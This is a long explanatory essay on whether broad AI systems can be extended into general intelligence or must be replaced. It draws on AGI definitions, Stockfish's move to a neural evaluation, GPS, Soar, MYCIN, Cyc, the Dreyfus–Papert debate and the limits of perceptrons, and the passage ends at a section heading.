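# Can a broad but not fully general AI system be extended into artificial general intelligence, or must it be replaced?

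## What can be kept from an AI system and what can be discarded

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has had two goals from the start. One is to build systems that do a particular job well, such as playing chess or recognising speech. The other is to build a system with the flexibility of a human mind, now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in the 2021 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, described both goals and counted every leading application of its day under the first. The systems that companies have since put into wide use can write, program, translate and answer questions on most subjects, but they still cannot do many things that people can, so they fit neither description well. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can be extended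 into an AGI or must be replaced with a different design.

An AI system has several parts, and its builders seldom keep or discard all of them together. Framing the disagreement as a choice between building on a system and abandoning it, as people often do, is therefore too coarse.

### Narrow, broad and general

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates performance from generality, which are often confused in discussions of AI. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. A chess program can have the highest level of performance but very little generality. The table gives the paper's five levels of performance, with the examples it listed in September 2023.

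| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
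| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; Stockfish, which plays chess | None yet |

A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level, but its mathematics and factual accuracy were only at the Emerging level, so its overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues called all these ratings approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for determining them.

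On this view, a system must also be able to learn new skills to count as general, because no developer can prepare it in advance for every use. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, made a similar distinction in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He wrote that when a narrow system's context changes a little, a person will generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did.

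Dividing AI systems into narrow and general leaves no place for those in between, which matter most here. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treated it as binary. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "Broad", for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several domains. Here, too, a broad system is one that is competent across many tasks but not the whole range that people manage, while a narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks.

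Today's broad systems are mostly language models, neural networks that first learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because the systems match or exceed experts on many tests but do badly at many other tasks.

How much an AI system lacks depends on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and general knowledge cannot make up for that gap under this scheme.

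Morris and colleagues set a different requirement, which is harder in one respect because no single person meets it. Their Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it is compared with accountants at accounting and with programmers at programming. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that no system with finite resources could be strong on so many tasks, and prefers to judge systems by how fast they adapt to new ones. The objection has some force, though Morris and colleagues do not require success on every task and already make learning a condition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, finds that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests.

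A measure of breadth needs a separate measure of depth, which is why there are two axes. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes a single number for generality. It starts from a model's average success over a distribution of tasks, but two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The paper therefore arranges tasks by difficulty, measures the spread S of a model's successes along that scale, and defines generality as 1/S. If a model solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it, the formula gives S² = H³/12, so a model that solves tasks only up to difficulty 1 is rated about thirty times as general as one that solves them up to difficulty 10.

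None of these definitions prescribes a design. Morris and colleagues made "capabilities, not processes" their first principle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which extended this work at Google DeepMind with a list of ten human cognitive faculties, also favours no mechanism. Such tests can help to tell whether somebody has built an AGI, but they don't specify what mechanisms it will contain.

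### The layers of a system

An AI system and what it depends on can be divided into four layers. The architecture is the system's fixed plan, which specifies its parts, how they connect and what each computes. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network. The training method is the objective and the procedure used to set those numbers. The surroundings are everything else the work depends on, namely data, hardware, software and tests.

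A new network is an architecture filled with more or less random weights, and it does nothing useful. During training, it produces an output, and the training procedure scores that output against the objective and adjusts each weight slightly to make a better score more likely next time. After many rounds, the weights hold what the system has learned. They usually don't work in a substantially different architecture, but engineers can reuse the data and often the training method. Engineers can also keep an architecture and replace the weights, as they have done many times with the transformer, the architecture behind most language models since 2017.

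So the verdict on a system can differ from layer to layer. AI100's panel said that the method for producing AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was general, but the program itself was not. Nobody could have turned AlphaGo's weights into a translator, but its training method could be applied to other problems. Critics of early AI warned of a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any success is a step toward the goal. That warning should also be applied to each layer separately, since a success may be progress in one layer but not in another.

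Language models now usually run inside a harness, software that manages their memory, their tools and repeated calls to the model. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the model and harness together, because people use them together and outsiders often cannot separate them. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. A test score may therefore rise because the harness changed, even if the model's weights did not.

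### What can happen to a system

Builders *extend* a system when they enlarge it or train it further while keeping its design and weights. They *keep it as a component* when it keeps running inside a larger system of a different design. They *use it to build* a successor when it serves as a teacher, supplies data or helps with the research, but is not part of the finished system. They *discard* it when they keep only the lessons they learned from it.

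The same terms apply to a single part of a system. A system can also go through several of these outcomes in turn, so any judgment about it should specify the date to which it applies.

### A small case: Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search works through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It uses a method called alpha-beta, which drops a line of play as soon as that line is certain to be worse than one already found. The evaluation scores how good the position at the end of each line looks. For twelve years it used a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned over many test games.

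On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second way of getting the number, a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had used first. A typical move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only part of the network each time, and an ordinary processor can run it fast enough. The developers kept the search, which now took its numbers from the network.

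Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two trials of the network against the hand-written formula. The network gained 92.8 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, over 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, and 89.5 over 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads. A lead of d Elo points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the first gain amounts to taking 63% of the game points where equal players would take 50%. The new version gained strength because it judged each position better, even though it looked at only about half as many a second, as Copeland noted in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

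Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reports a gain of 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11, but that includes other tuning. About 90 points is a fairer estimate of the gain from the network.

The hand-written formula stayed in the program for a time. Later that August, the developers found that the program did best when it used the network for positions where material was fairly even and the old formula, which was quicker, for lopsided ones. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the change, this combination added about 20 more Elo. An observer that autumn could have concluded that a strong chess program needed both hand-written knowledge and a learned network.

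That conclusion lasted less than three years, until the Stockfish developers removed the formula in July 2023. According to their note on the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, they had kept the formula unchanged in the hope that it would provide ideas for the network or the search, but it had provided none. The formula made up roughly a quarter of the program's code. In three trials of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo, or at most around a third of a percentage point of score.

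The developers had suggested that a faster, less accurate network might take over the lopsided positions. In 2024 Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, included a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided. Stockfish 19 removed that network in September 2026 because it had been Stockfish's weakness in some positions, so lopsided positions no longer had a separate network.

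Meanwhile the network itself kept changing. For Stockfish 13 the developers retrained it on billions of positions, which together with other improvements added at least 35 Elo. For Stockfish 14 they redesigned its architecture and trained it on billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish and billions more from Leela Chess Zero, a rival program built around a neural network. Both programs thus helped to train the new network without becoming part of it. The hand-written formula may have contributed in the same way to the first network in 2020. That network learned from evaluations of millions of positions, and if the old Stockfish made them, the formula still has a little influence through that training. The announcement does not specify which program made the evaluations.

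Later versions of Stockfish kept the search from early 2020 and still run a refined form of it. They also kept Fishtest, the system that plays old and new versions against each other on volunteers' computers, and developers used it to test both the formula and the network. The formula remained in the program for three more years and was then removed. Each set of network weights has lasted only until about the next retraining.

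Stockfish has remained a chess program throughout. The 90 points made it stronger at chess but no more general, so the case is not evidence about AGI either way. It is useful because every change has a date and a measured gain or loss, which is rare in the larger history of AI.

### The two claims

Optimists about present systems think that a broad system such as a language model already has most of what an AGI needs, and that further training, lasting memory, better tools or new senses will supply the rest. Their opponents think AGI needs a different design from the start, because what is missing is part of a system's basic structure and can't be added later.

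In 2021, AI100's panel called transformers that learn from unlabelled data "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems", but it also thought that AI might never gain general intelligence without a closer connection to the physical world.

The claim that a broad system can be extended would gain support if such a system acquired an ability it had clearly lacked, such as lasting learning, while still relying mainly on its original architecture and weights. Repeated failure of additions to overcome the same limitation, followed by the success of a system with a different design, would support the claim that it must be replaced. A mixed result is quite possible, with a language model kept as a component of a system its designers would hardly recognise. The two sides would then have to argue over which part was responsible for the system's abilities. Using language models to build an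 AGI would not favour either claim, because someone who expects replacement can accept that they will help to write its code and produce its data, and deny only that their architecture and weights will be inside it.

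## General problem solvers and expert systems, 1957 to 1995

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, could only find proofs in symbolic logic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a survey of Newell's research, explains that the three men wanted one system that could work in many subjects, instead of a separate program for each, and that would also serve as a theory of how people solve problems. Newell later called GPS the first program with "pretensions to generality", which makes it the earliest test of whether a broad system can be extended.

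### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon described the General Problem Solver (GPS) in a conference paper printed in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). GPS represents a problem in terms of objects and operators. An object is a situation, such as a chess position or a line of algebra. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move does in chess. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that turns the starting object into the desired one.

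GPS finds the sequence mainly by means-ends analysis. It compares the two objects, picks the most important difference between them and selects an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator does not yet apply, GPS sets a subgoal of making it apply and treats this as a new problem of the same form. The paper illustrates this with a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

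The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. Three disks are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and can use peg B along the way. Somebody first has to rank the differences for GPS, and the useful ranking puts the large disk's position first, then the medium disk's, then the small one's.

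1. GPS compares the start with the goal. The most important difference is that the large disk is on A and should be on C, so GPS selects the move that takes it there.
2. The move is illegal while the other two disks lie on top. They cannot wait on C either, so GPS sets up the subgoal of getting both to B.
3. Within that subgoal the medium disk matters most, and it cannot go to B until the small disk is out of the way on C. Nothing blocks the small disk, so GPS moves it to C.
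4. GPS moves the medium disk to B and the small disk on top of it. Now the large disk can go to C.
5. GPS compares the new situation with the goal. The medium disk should be on C, but the small disk is on top of it. GPS moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C, and finally the small disk to C.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. With n disks, the solver has to move n − 1 disks aside, move the largest, and move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1.

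Much of this success comes from the ranking. In the paper's worked example from logic, GPS rejects a subgoal if its difference is no easier than the one it is meant to help remove. Suppose somebody had ranked the small disk's position as the hardest difference. GPS would move the small disk straight to C and then try to get the medium disk there too. To make room, it would have to move the small disk off C again. But the same rule would make GPS reject that subgoal, because the small disk's position is a harder difference than the medium disk's, and it would get stuck after one move.

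Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a form of planning. GPS leaves out some details of a problem, solves the simplified version and uses that solution as a guide to the original. This can greatly shorten the search because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, a six-step problem has a million possible sequences, while three separate two-step problems have only 300 in total. A plan can turn out to be useless, however. In the paper's example, the first plan failed when GPS tried to carry it out, and the second worked.

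### What people had to supply

Newell, Shaw and Simon called their General Problem Solver (GPS) "general" because it separated method from subject matter. The goals and methods stayed the same, and a person added definitions for each new subject. For symbolic logic they supplied twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a ranking of the differences and a table that matched differences to operators. For trigonometry they wrote new operators, dropped two of the differences and replaced the table with a comparison between the expression and each operator's result. GPS could then prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

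George Ernst and Newell later tried to widen the range of problems GPS could handle. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) is about the difficulty in doing this, which was to find a notation flexible enough for many kinds of problem but regular enough for the program's methods to work on. Their book *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a 1966 thesis, covers eleven tasks. The table lists seven of them, with the descriptions a person had to write before GPS could start.

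| Task | How the person described a situation | What the person listed as operators |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Which disks are on which peg | Moving a disk |
| Missionaries and cannibals | Who is on each river bank, and where the boat is | Crossing with one or two passengers |
| Monkey and bananas | Where the monkey, box and bananas are | Walking, pushing the box, climbing, grasping |
| Water jugs | How much water each jug holds | Filling, emptying and pouring |
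| Integration | A mathematical expression | Standard integrals and rules of algebra |
| Parsing a sentence | A string of words | Rules of grammar |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Where the walker is and which bridges remain | Crossing a bridge |

The other four tasks were theorem-proving in predicate logic, a second river-crossing puzzle, a puzzle with three coins and the completion of letter series. GPS solved every task except the Königsberg one, which asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. GPS could search for one and fail, but it could not discover that the task was impossible.

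A program that handles both integration and river crossings is less narrow than the Logic Theorist. But all eleven problems were small exercises with exact rules, and a person had done much of the thinking in setting them up. Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the original vision as a program that could solve any problem "given a suitable description". For most problems other than puzzles, finding that description is a large part of the work.

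GPS's builders saw part of this in 1959, when they wrote in *Computers and Automation* that beyond a certain point GPS would have to discover special methods for each subject, such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines" for trigonometry. The only learning they could point to was a way for GPS to work out which operators affect which differences.

### From GPS to Soar

Newell worked on these limits for much of the next thirty years, but not by enlarging GPS. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes his work after GPS as an effort to identify and remove the inflexibilities that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

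For his evidence, he and Simon recorded volunteers who talked aloud while they solved puzzles, and compared each step with what GPS did. The volunteers often chose a step because of something particular in the situation, not because it reduced the difference from the goal. They also moved between rough plans and details more flexibly than GPS ever did. The program's subroutines, which had no information about the larger problem, tended to search deeper and deeper along one line.

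These observations led Newell and Simon to production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The program repeatedly checks its rules against the current situation and acts on those that match, so a programmer can add knowledge without specifying exactly when to use it. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell lectured on production rules at Stanford in 1967, and two members of his audience, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, adopted them for DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. In the 1970s, Newell tried to build a large production system that people could instruct in general terms, an attempt he called "a first-class failure". But it produced the OPS family of rule languages and helped lead to R1, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation.

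Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom brought these parts together in Soar, which they began in 1982 and presented in 1987 as an architecture for general intelligence. Soar represents every task as a search through a space of situations, as GPS did, but production rules propose and compare the operators. When the rules do not settle what to do next, which is called an impasse, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve it using whatever other knowledge it has. Once the impasse is resolved, a process called chunking turns the result into a new rule, so Soar can avoid the impasse under similar conditions.

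Means-ends analysis controlled all of GPS, but in Soar it is one of several ways of behaving, and appears when the available rules favour operators that reduce a difference. Soar's basic mechanism also includes learning, which GPS almost completely lacked. Soar's builders tested it on the old puzzles and on part of R1's industrial job, so one architecture covered both.

Newell and his colleagues replaced the GPS program but reused parts of its design in Soar. They could hardly have carried over the code, since they had written GPS in their own language from the 1950s and built Soar on one of the OPS languages. GPS is therefore a much better example of continuity in ideas than in programs. Soar did not complete the original project, however. It could learn from its own problem solving, but people still had to write most of the rules it started with.

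### MYCIN and EMYCIN

The builders of expert systems stopped relying mainly on general methods. They thought that a program performs well because of the knowledge it contains about its subject, and that a fairly simple procedure can use this knowledge.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It had several hundred production rules. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism is rod-shaped, does not hold the Gram stain and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied the rules. It began with a question, such as which organism was responsible, found the rules that could answer it, and checked their conditions by using further rules or asking the doctor.

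MYCIN's rules included numbers for the strength of the evidence. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. The formula was convenient, but it could overstate the strength of the evidence when two rules relied on the same observation.

MYCIN did well in its narrow field. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatment recommendations for ten cases of meningitis without being told which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The trial was small and tested only one branch of medicine, and hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use.

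William van Melle, also at Stanford, then took out MYCIN's medical rules and kept the rest, including the inference engine and the facilities for explaining conclusions. He called the result EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". Other teams added new rules to build systems such as PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and SACON, which advised engineers on how to analyse the strength of structures. PUFF went into clinical use only after its developers had rewritten it in another programming language, so the version used in clinics did not contain EMYCIN's code.

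To make EMYCIN, van Melle kept MYCIN's engine and discarded its knowledge, much as Stockfish's developers later kept the search and discarded the hand-written evaluation. This gave the engine a wider range of possible uses. It was best suited to problems in which a program weighs evidence for a fixed set of conclusions, and it was a poor basis for planning or for following events as they change. Each system built on it was as narrow as MYCIN. PUFF, for example, contained no rules about meningitis. Nobody could get a broad system simply by combining the rules of PUFF, SACON and MYCIN in one program, because their authors had written them with different meanings and assumptions in mind.

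### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems lacked common sense. They could fail absurdly just outside their subjects because they contained no knowledge of the ordinary world. His example was a medical program that would diagnose measles in a rusty car. In 1984, at the research consortium MCC in Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it.

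In one demonstration, Lenat used Cyc to search for pictures by their captions. Asked for someone smiling, Cyc could find a picture captioned "a man helping his daughter take her first step". The caption doesn't mention smiling, but Cyc could link it to the request by reasoning from statements to the effect that parents love their children, that people are happy when those they love reach a milestone, that a first step is a milestone and that happy people smile.

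Writing such statements was harder than listing facts, because many are true only in a particular context. For example, "Dracula is a vampire" is true within the novel, although vampires do not exist. Lenat's team gave up on keeping the whole collection consistent and divided it into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. They also added many special-purpose reasoning modules, because a single general procedure was too slow on a collection of that size.

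In 1995 Lenat estimated that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and contained roughly 100,000 concepts and a million statements. By the early 2020s Cycorp, the company he had founded to continue the project, reported about 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of statements. Lenat had expected that after about a decade of writing by hand, Cyc would contain enough to learn most of the rest by reading. That did not happen on schedule, and staff were still writing statements by hand decades later.

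Outsiders have found the result difficult to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to the goal of giving computers common sense, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, had visited the project in 1994 with a list of everyday questions and found that Cyc lacked the facts to answer many of them. Project Halo, run a decade later, was closer to a controlled test. Three teams each had a few months to encode about seventy pages of a chemistry textbook, and their systems then answered exam questions. Cycorp was the only team to start from a huge store of general knowledge, and its system scored lowest. If accumulated knowledge makes the next subject easier to learn, the test should have shown some benefit. The result does not show that Cyc's store was useless, because chemistry exams require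 little common sense.

Cyc found paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers search medical records. The strongest defence of Cyc is that it may have been too small, since even 2,000 person-years of work may capture far less than a person learns in childhood. But there was no measure of how much knowledge would be enough, so Lenat could make that defence however large Cyc became. Richard Sutton later made the general argument against hand-built knowledge in an essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Cyc was extended more persistently than any other system of its period, but four decades of additions did not make it general.

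### The first-step fallacy

Critics had questioned this kind of extension long before Cyc. Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any task that people could by 1985, as Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recalls. The argument behind such forecasts, with its hidden premise written out, goes like this:

1. Programs of the present kind have solved some problems that require intelligence in people.
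2. General intelligence differs from these successes only in degree, so that more steps of the same kind will reach it.
3. Therefore present programs are first steps towards general intelligence, and further work will complete the journey.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the first premise does not support the second. He called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it a central part of his criticism of AI. The usual comparison is with someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. The climber does get steadily closer until the top of the tree, but cannot reach the moon by climbing.

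An early success raises the odds that a path leads to the goal only if that success was more likely on a path that reaches the goal than on one that stops short. A tree climber and a rocket engineer would both expect to gain the first ten metres, so gaining them leaves the odds about the same. The objection therefore defeats a bad argument for extension but doesn't provide one for replacement. To conclude that a path ends, a critic has to name an obstacle and show why further steps of the same kind cannot get past it.

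In 1960, Bar-Hillel described an obstacle to machine translation. He placed the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a short story about a boy who has lost his toy box. A reader understands that the pen is an enclosure for a child, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program then conceivable could use such knowledge, and he did not think that anyone could supply it all. This was a real obstacle for programs that relied on dictionaries and grammar, but not for every possible program, since language models now usually handle sentences like this one.

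Dreyfus (1972) made a broader criticism in *What Computers Can't Do*, arguing that AI researchers relied on several assumptions inherited from philosophy. The two most relevant here are that people can express everything they know in formal rules that hold regardless of context, and that the world consists of independent facts to which such rules could apply. Dreyfus argued instead that people see at once what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and practical skills. A computer that starts from isolated facts has to work out which are relevant, and the number it might have to consider has no obvious limit unless somebody restricts the situation in advance.

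GPS fits this description well. Laird and Rosenbloom, who are sympathetic to GPS, list among its weaknesses that a programmer had to decide which features of a situation to include, a problem GPS never directly addressed. Cyc is close to a direct test of the claim about formal rules, and its history gives Dreyfus considerable support. But the obstacle he named applies to one kind of design, in which people write the knowledge down as explicit statements. Dreyfus accepted that someone could in principle build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being. His conclusion about digital computers in general also depended on the premise that they can work only from explicit facts and rules about the world, which the history of GPS and Cyc cannot establish.

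### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, had attacked the reasoning four years before the book came out. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus's earlier papers with a good deal of scorn. He mainly complained that Dreyfus treated the difficulties Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. For example, Dreyfus had written as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry in turn, although programmers already had faster methods.

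Papert also argued that all computers have limits, as people do, but that a limit has no bearing on research until somebody says where it is. He thought Dreyfus ran into difficulty whenever he tried to do so. Some computers could play chess to some degree, and a chess program had recently beaten Dreyfus. Papert thought it was more useful to ask how well computers could play, and with what resources, than whether they could play at all.

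Papert answered the charge that AI had stagnated by comparing it with aviation. The pioneers built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who counted only finished machines would mistake the second period for a lack of progress. The comparison is a fair warning about how to measure progress, but weak evidence that AI was progressing, because a field at a dead end can also produce specialised problems. Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist at Harvard, described the disagreement well in his preface to Dreyfus's book, as one over whether slow progress was a sign of insurmountable barriers or normal for hard work that would eventually succeed.

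Finally, Papert wrote that even if the failures showed that a task was beyond the computers of the day, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. Extra capacity would help GPS less than this suggests. If every step offers ten choices, a machine a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time, and the added speed does not help decide how to describe the problem. Extra capacity did turn out to matter a great deal for methods that learn from data.

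Dreyfus therefore had good grounds for doubting that hand-written symbols and rules would grow into general intelligence, and Papert was too confident about such programs. But Papert was right that Dreyfus had no good grounds for extending the doubt to every program a digital computer could run. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky met the standard Papert had set for Dreyfus by proving exact limits for perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network.

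## Neural networks abandoned and taken up again, 1958 to 2012

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron to recognise patterns without a person writing rules for it. Other researchers were then modelling the brain with logical circuits. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) argued that their approach had to be replaced because refining its principles could never account for biological intelligence, and that "a difference in principle" was needed. By 1970 most AI researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the perceptron. That view lasted until the 1980s, and by 2012 a distant descendant of the perceptron was the best system for recognising objects in photographs.

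### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's machine has a "retina" of points that are either on or off. Each association unit receives signals from randomly chosen points. Some signals excite it and others inhibit it, and it fires if their sum reaches a threshold. The response units add up signals from the association units, and the strongest response is the machine's answer. Training changes how strongly each association unit influences the responses, but the random connections to the retina stay fixed.

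In the simplified form that later became standard, a unit has inputs x₁ to xₙ, a weight for each input and a threshold θ. It fires if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > θ. After a wrong answer, the training procedure adds the inputs to the weights if the unit should have fired, and subtracts them if it should not have.

This procedure always finds suitable weights if any exist. Each example can be treated as a vector, and the threshold as one more weight. If no example is longer than M, and some set of weights of length 1 leaves a gap of at least δ on each side of the boundary between the two classes, the procedure needs at most (M/δ)² corrections. If no suitable weights exist, it keeps making corrections forever.

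Rosenblatt simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704 computer and reported that the results agreed with his theory. He also found that a perceptron could learn to name the colour of a shape on the left, but that a request such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard because it depended on a relation between two things. He thought such requests would need a system "more advanced in principle". Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) recall in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that a year later he was claiming the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas.

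### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked which patterns a perceptron could recognise if its weights could be set to any values, so their main results do not depend on how it learns.

The smallest example of such a limit is "exclusive or", or XOR. The unit must fire if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single threshold unit that receives only x₁ and x₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

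- With both inputs off, it must not fire, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first on, it must fire, so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ > θ.
- With both on, it must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Training therefore cannot help, because no correct weights exist.

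A perceptron can compute XOR, although people often say that Minsky and Papert proved it cannot. If an association unit fires only when both inputs are on, its output is x₁x₂, and the response unit can use the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.5. Minsky and Papert therefore classified patterns by "order", which their paper *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* defines as the smallest number of points that each association unit must be able to examine. XOR has order 2. Parity, or whether an odd or even number of points is on, has order n for a retina of n points, so at least one association unit must examine the whole retina.

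Minsky and Papert also proved a more serious limit, that a perceptron cannot recognise whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece, if each association unit can examine only a small region. Their proof used four long figures, but the idea can be shown with three long parallel lines. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is separate. The figure is connected only if one stroke goes up and the other goes down.

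When both strokes are up, the figure is disconnected, so the perceptron's total must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. Moving only the right stroke down must do the same. No unit receives input from both ends, so moving both strokes down adds the two increases together and raises the total further. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected, although it is in two pieces. This is the XOR problem again, with the two ends as the inputs.

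Building a larger machine of the same kind would not have helped much. Minsky and Papert calculated that, to tell whether a figure on a retina of 100 by 100 points is connected, a perceptron needs units that each examine many hundreds of points. There are so many possible units of that size that a random selection is unlikely to include the right ones. For some other patterns, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest would be impractically large, or training would take too long. Minsky and Papert complained that experimenters ignored limits that become apparent only when a small model is enlarged.

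### Adding a hidden layer

A network can compute XOR without a special unit for the product if it has two ordinary threshold units between the inputs and the output. These are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. The first, h₁, fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and the second, h₂, fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
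|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first hidden unit detects whether at least one input is on, and the second detects whether both are. The output unit is still a single threshold unit, but it now receives h₁ and h₂ instead of x₁ and x₂, which makes the problem easy.

The proof about a single unit remains correct, but it does not apply to this network. A proof of a limit covers only systems that meet its assumptions, and a system may no longer meet them once it is extended. A perceptron remains subject to the connectedness theorem however many association units with small regions it has, but adding another layer can take it outside the theorem.

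Minsky and Papert knew about such networks. The one above belongs to a class they called Gamba perceptrons, in which the first-layer units are threshold units that may examine every point. But they proved much less about machines with several layers. In the book's conclusion, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, they offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem.

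Minsky was still defending the book decades later, in an undated comment posted online under his name. He was right that later training methods did not refute its theorems, which are about whether suitable weights exist. But he also wrote that, to recognise connectedness, a network without loops would need about as many layers as the retina has points, though he admitted he lacked a good proof. That estimate is far too high. A network can first compute which points have a path of one step between them, then two steps, then four, doubling the distance each time. For 10,000 points, 14 doublings of two layers each are enough, or about thirty layers in total. This design is hardly practical, since each doubling would need around a trillion units, but its size does not grow exponentially with the retina.

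### Out of favour

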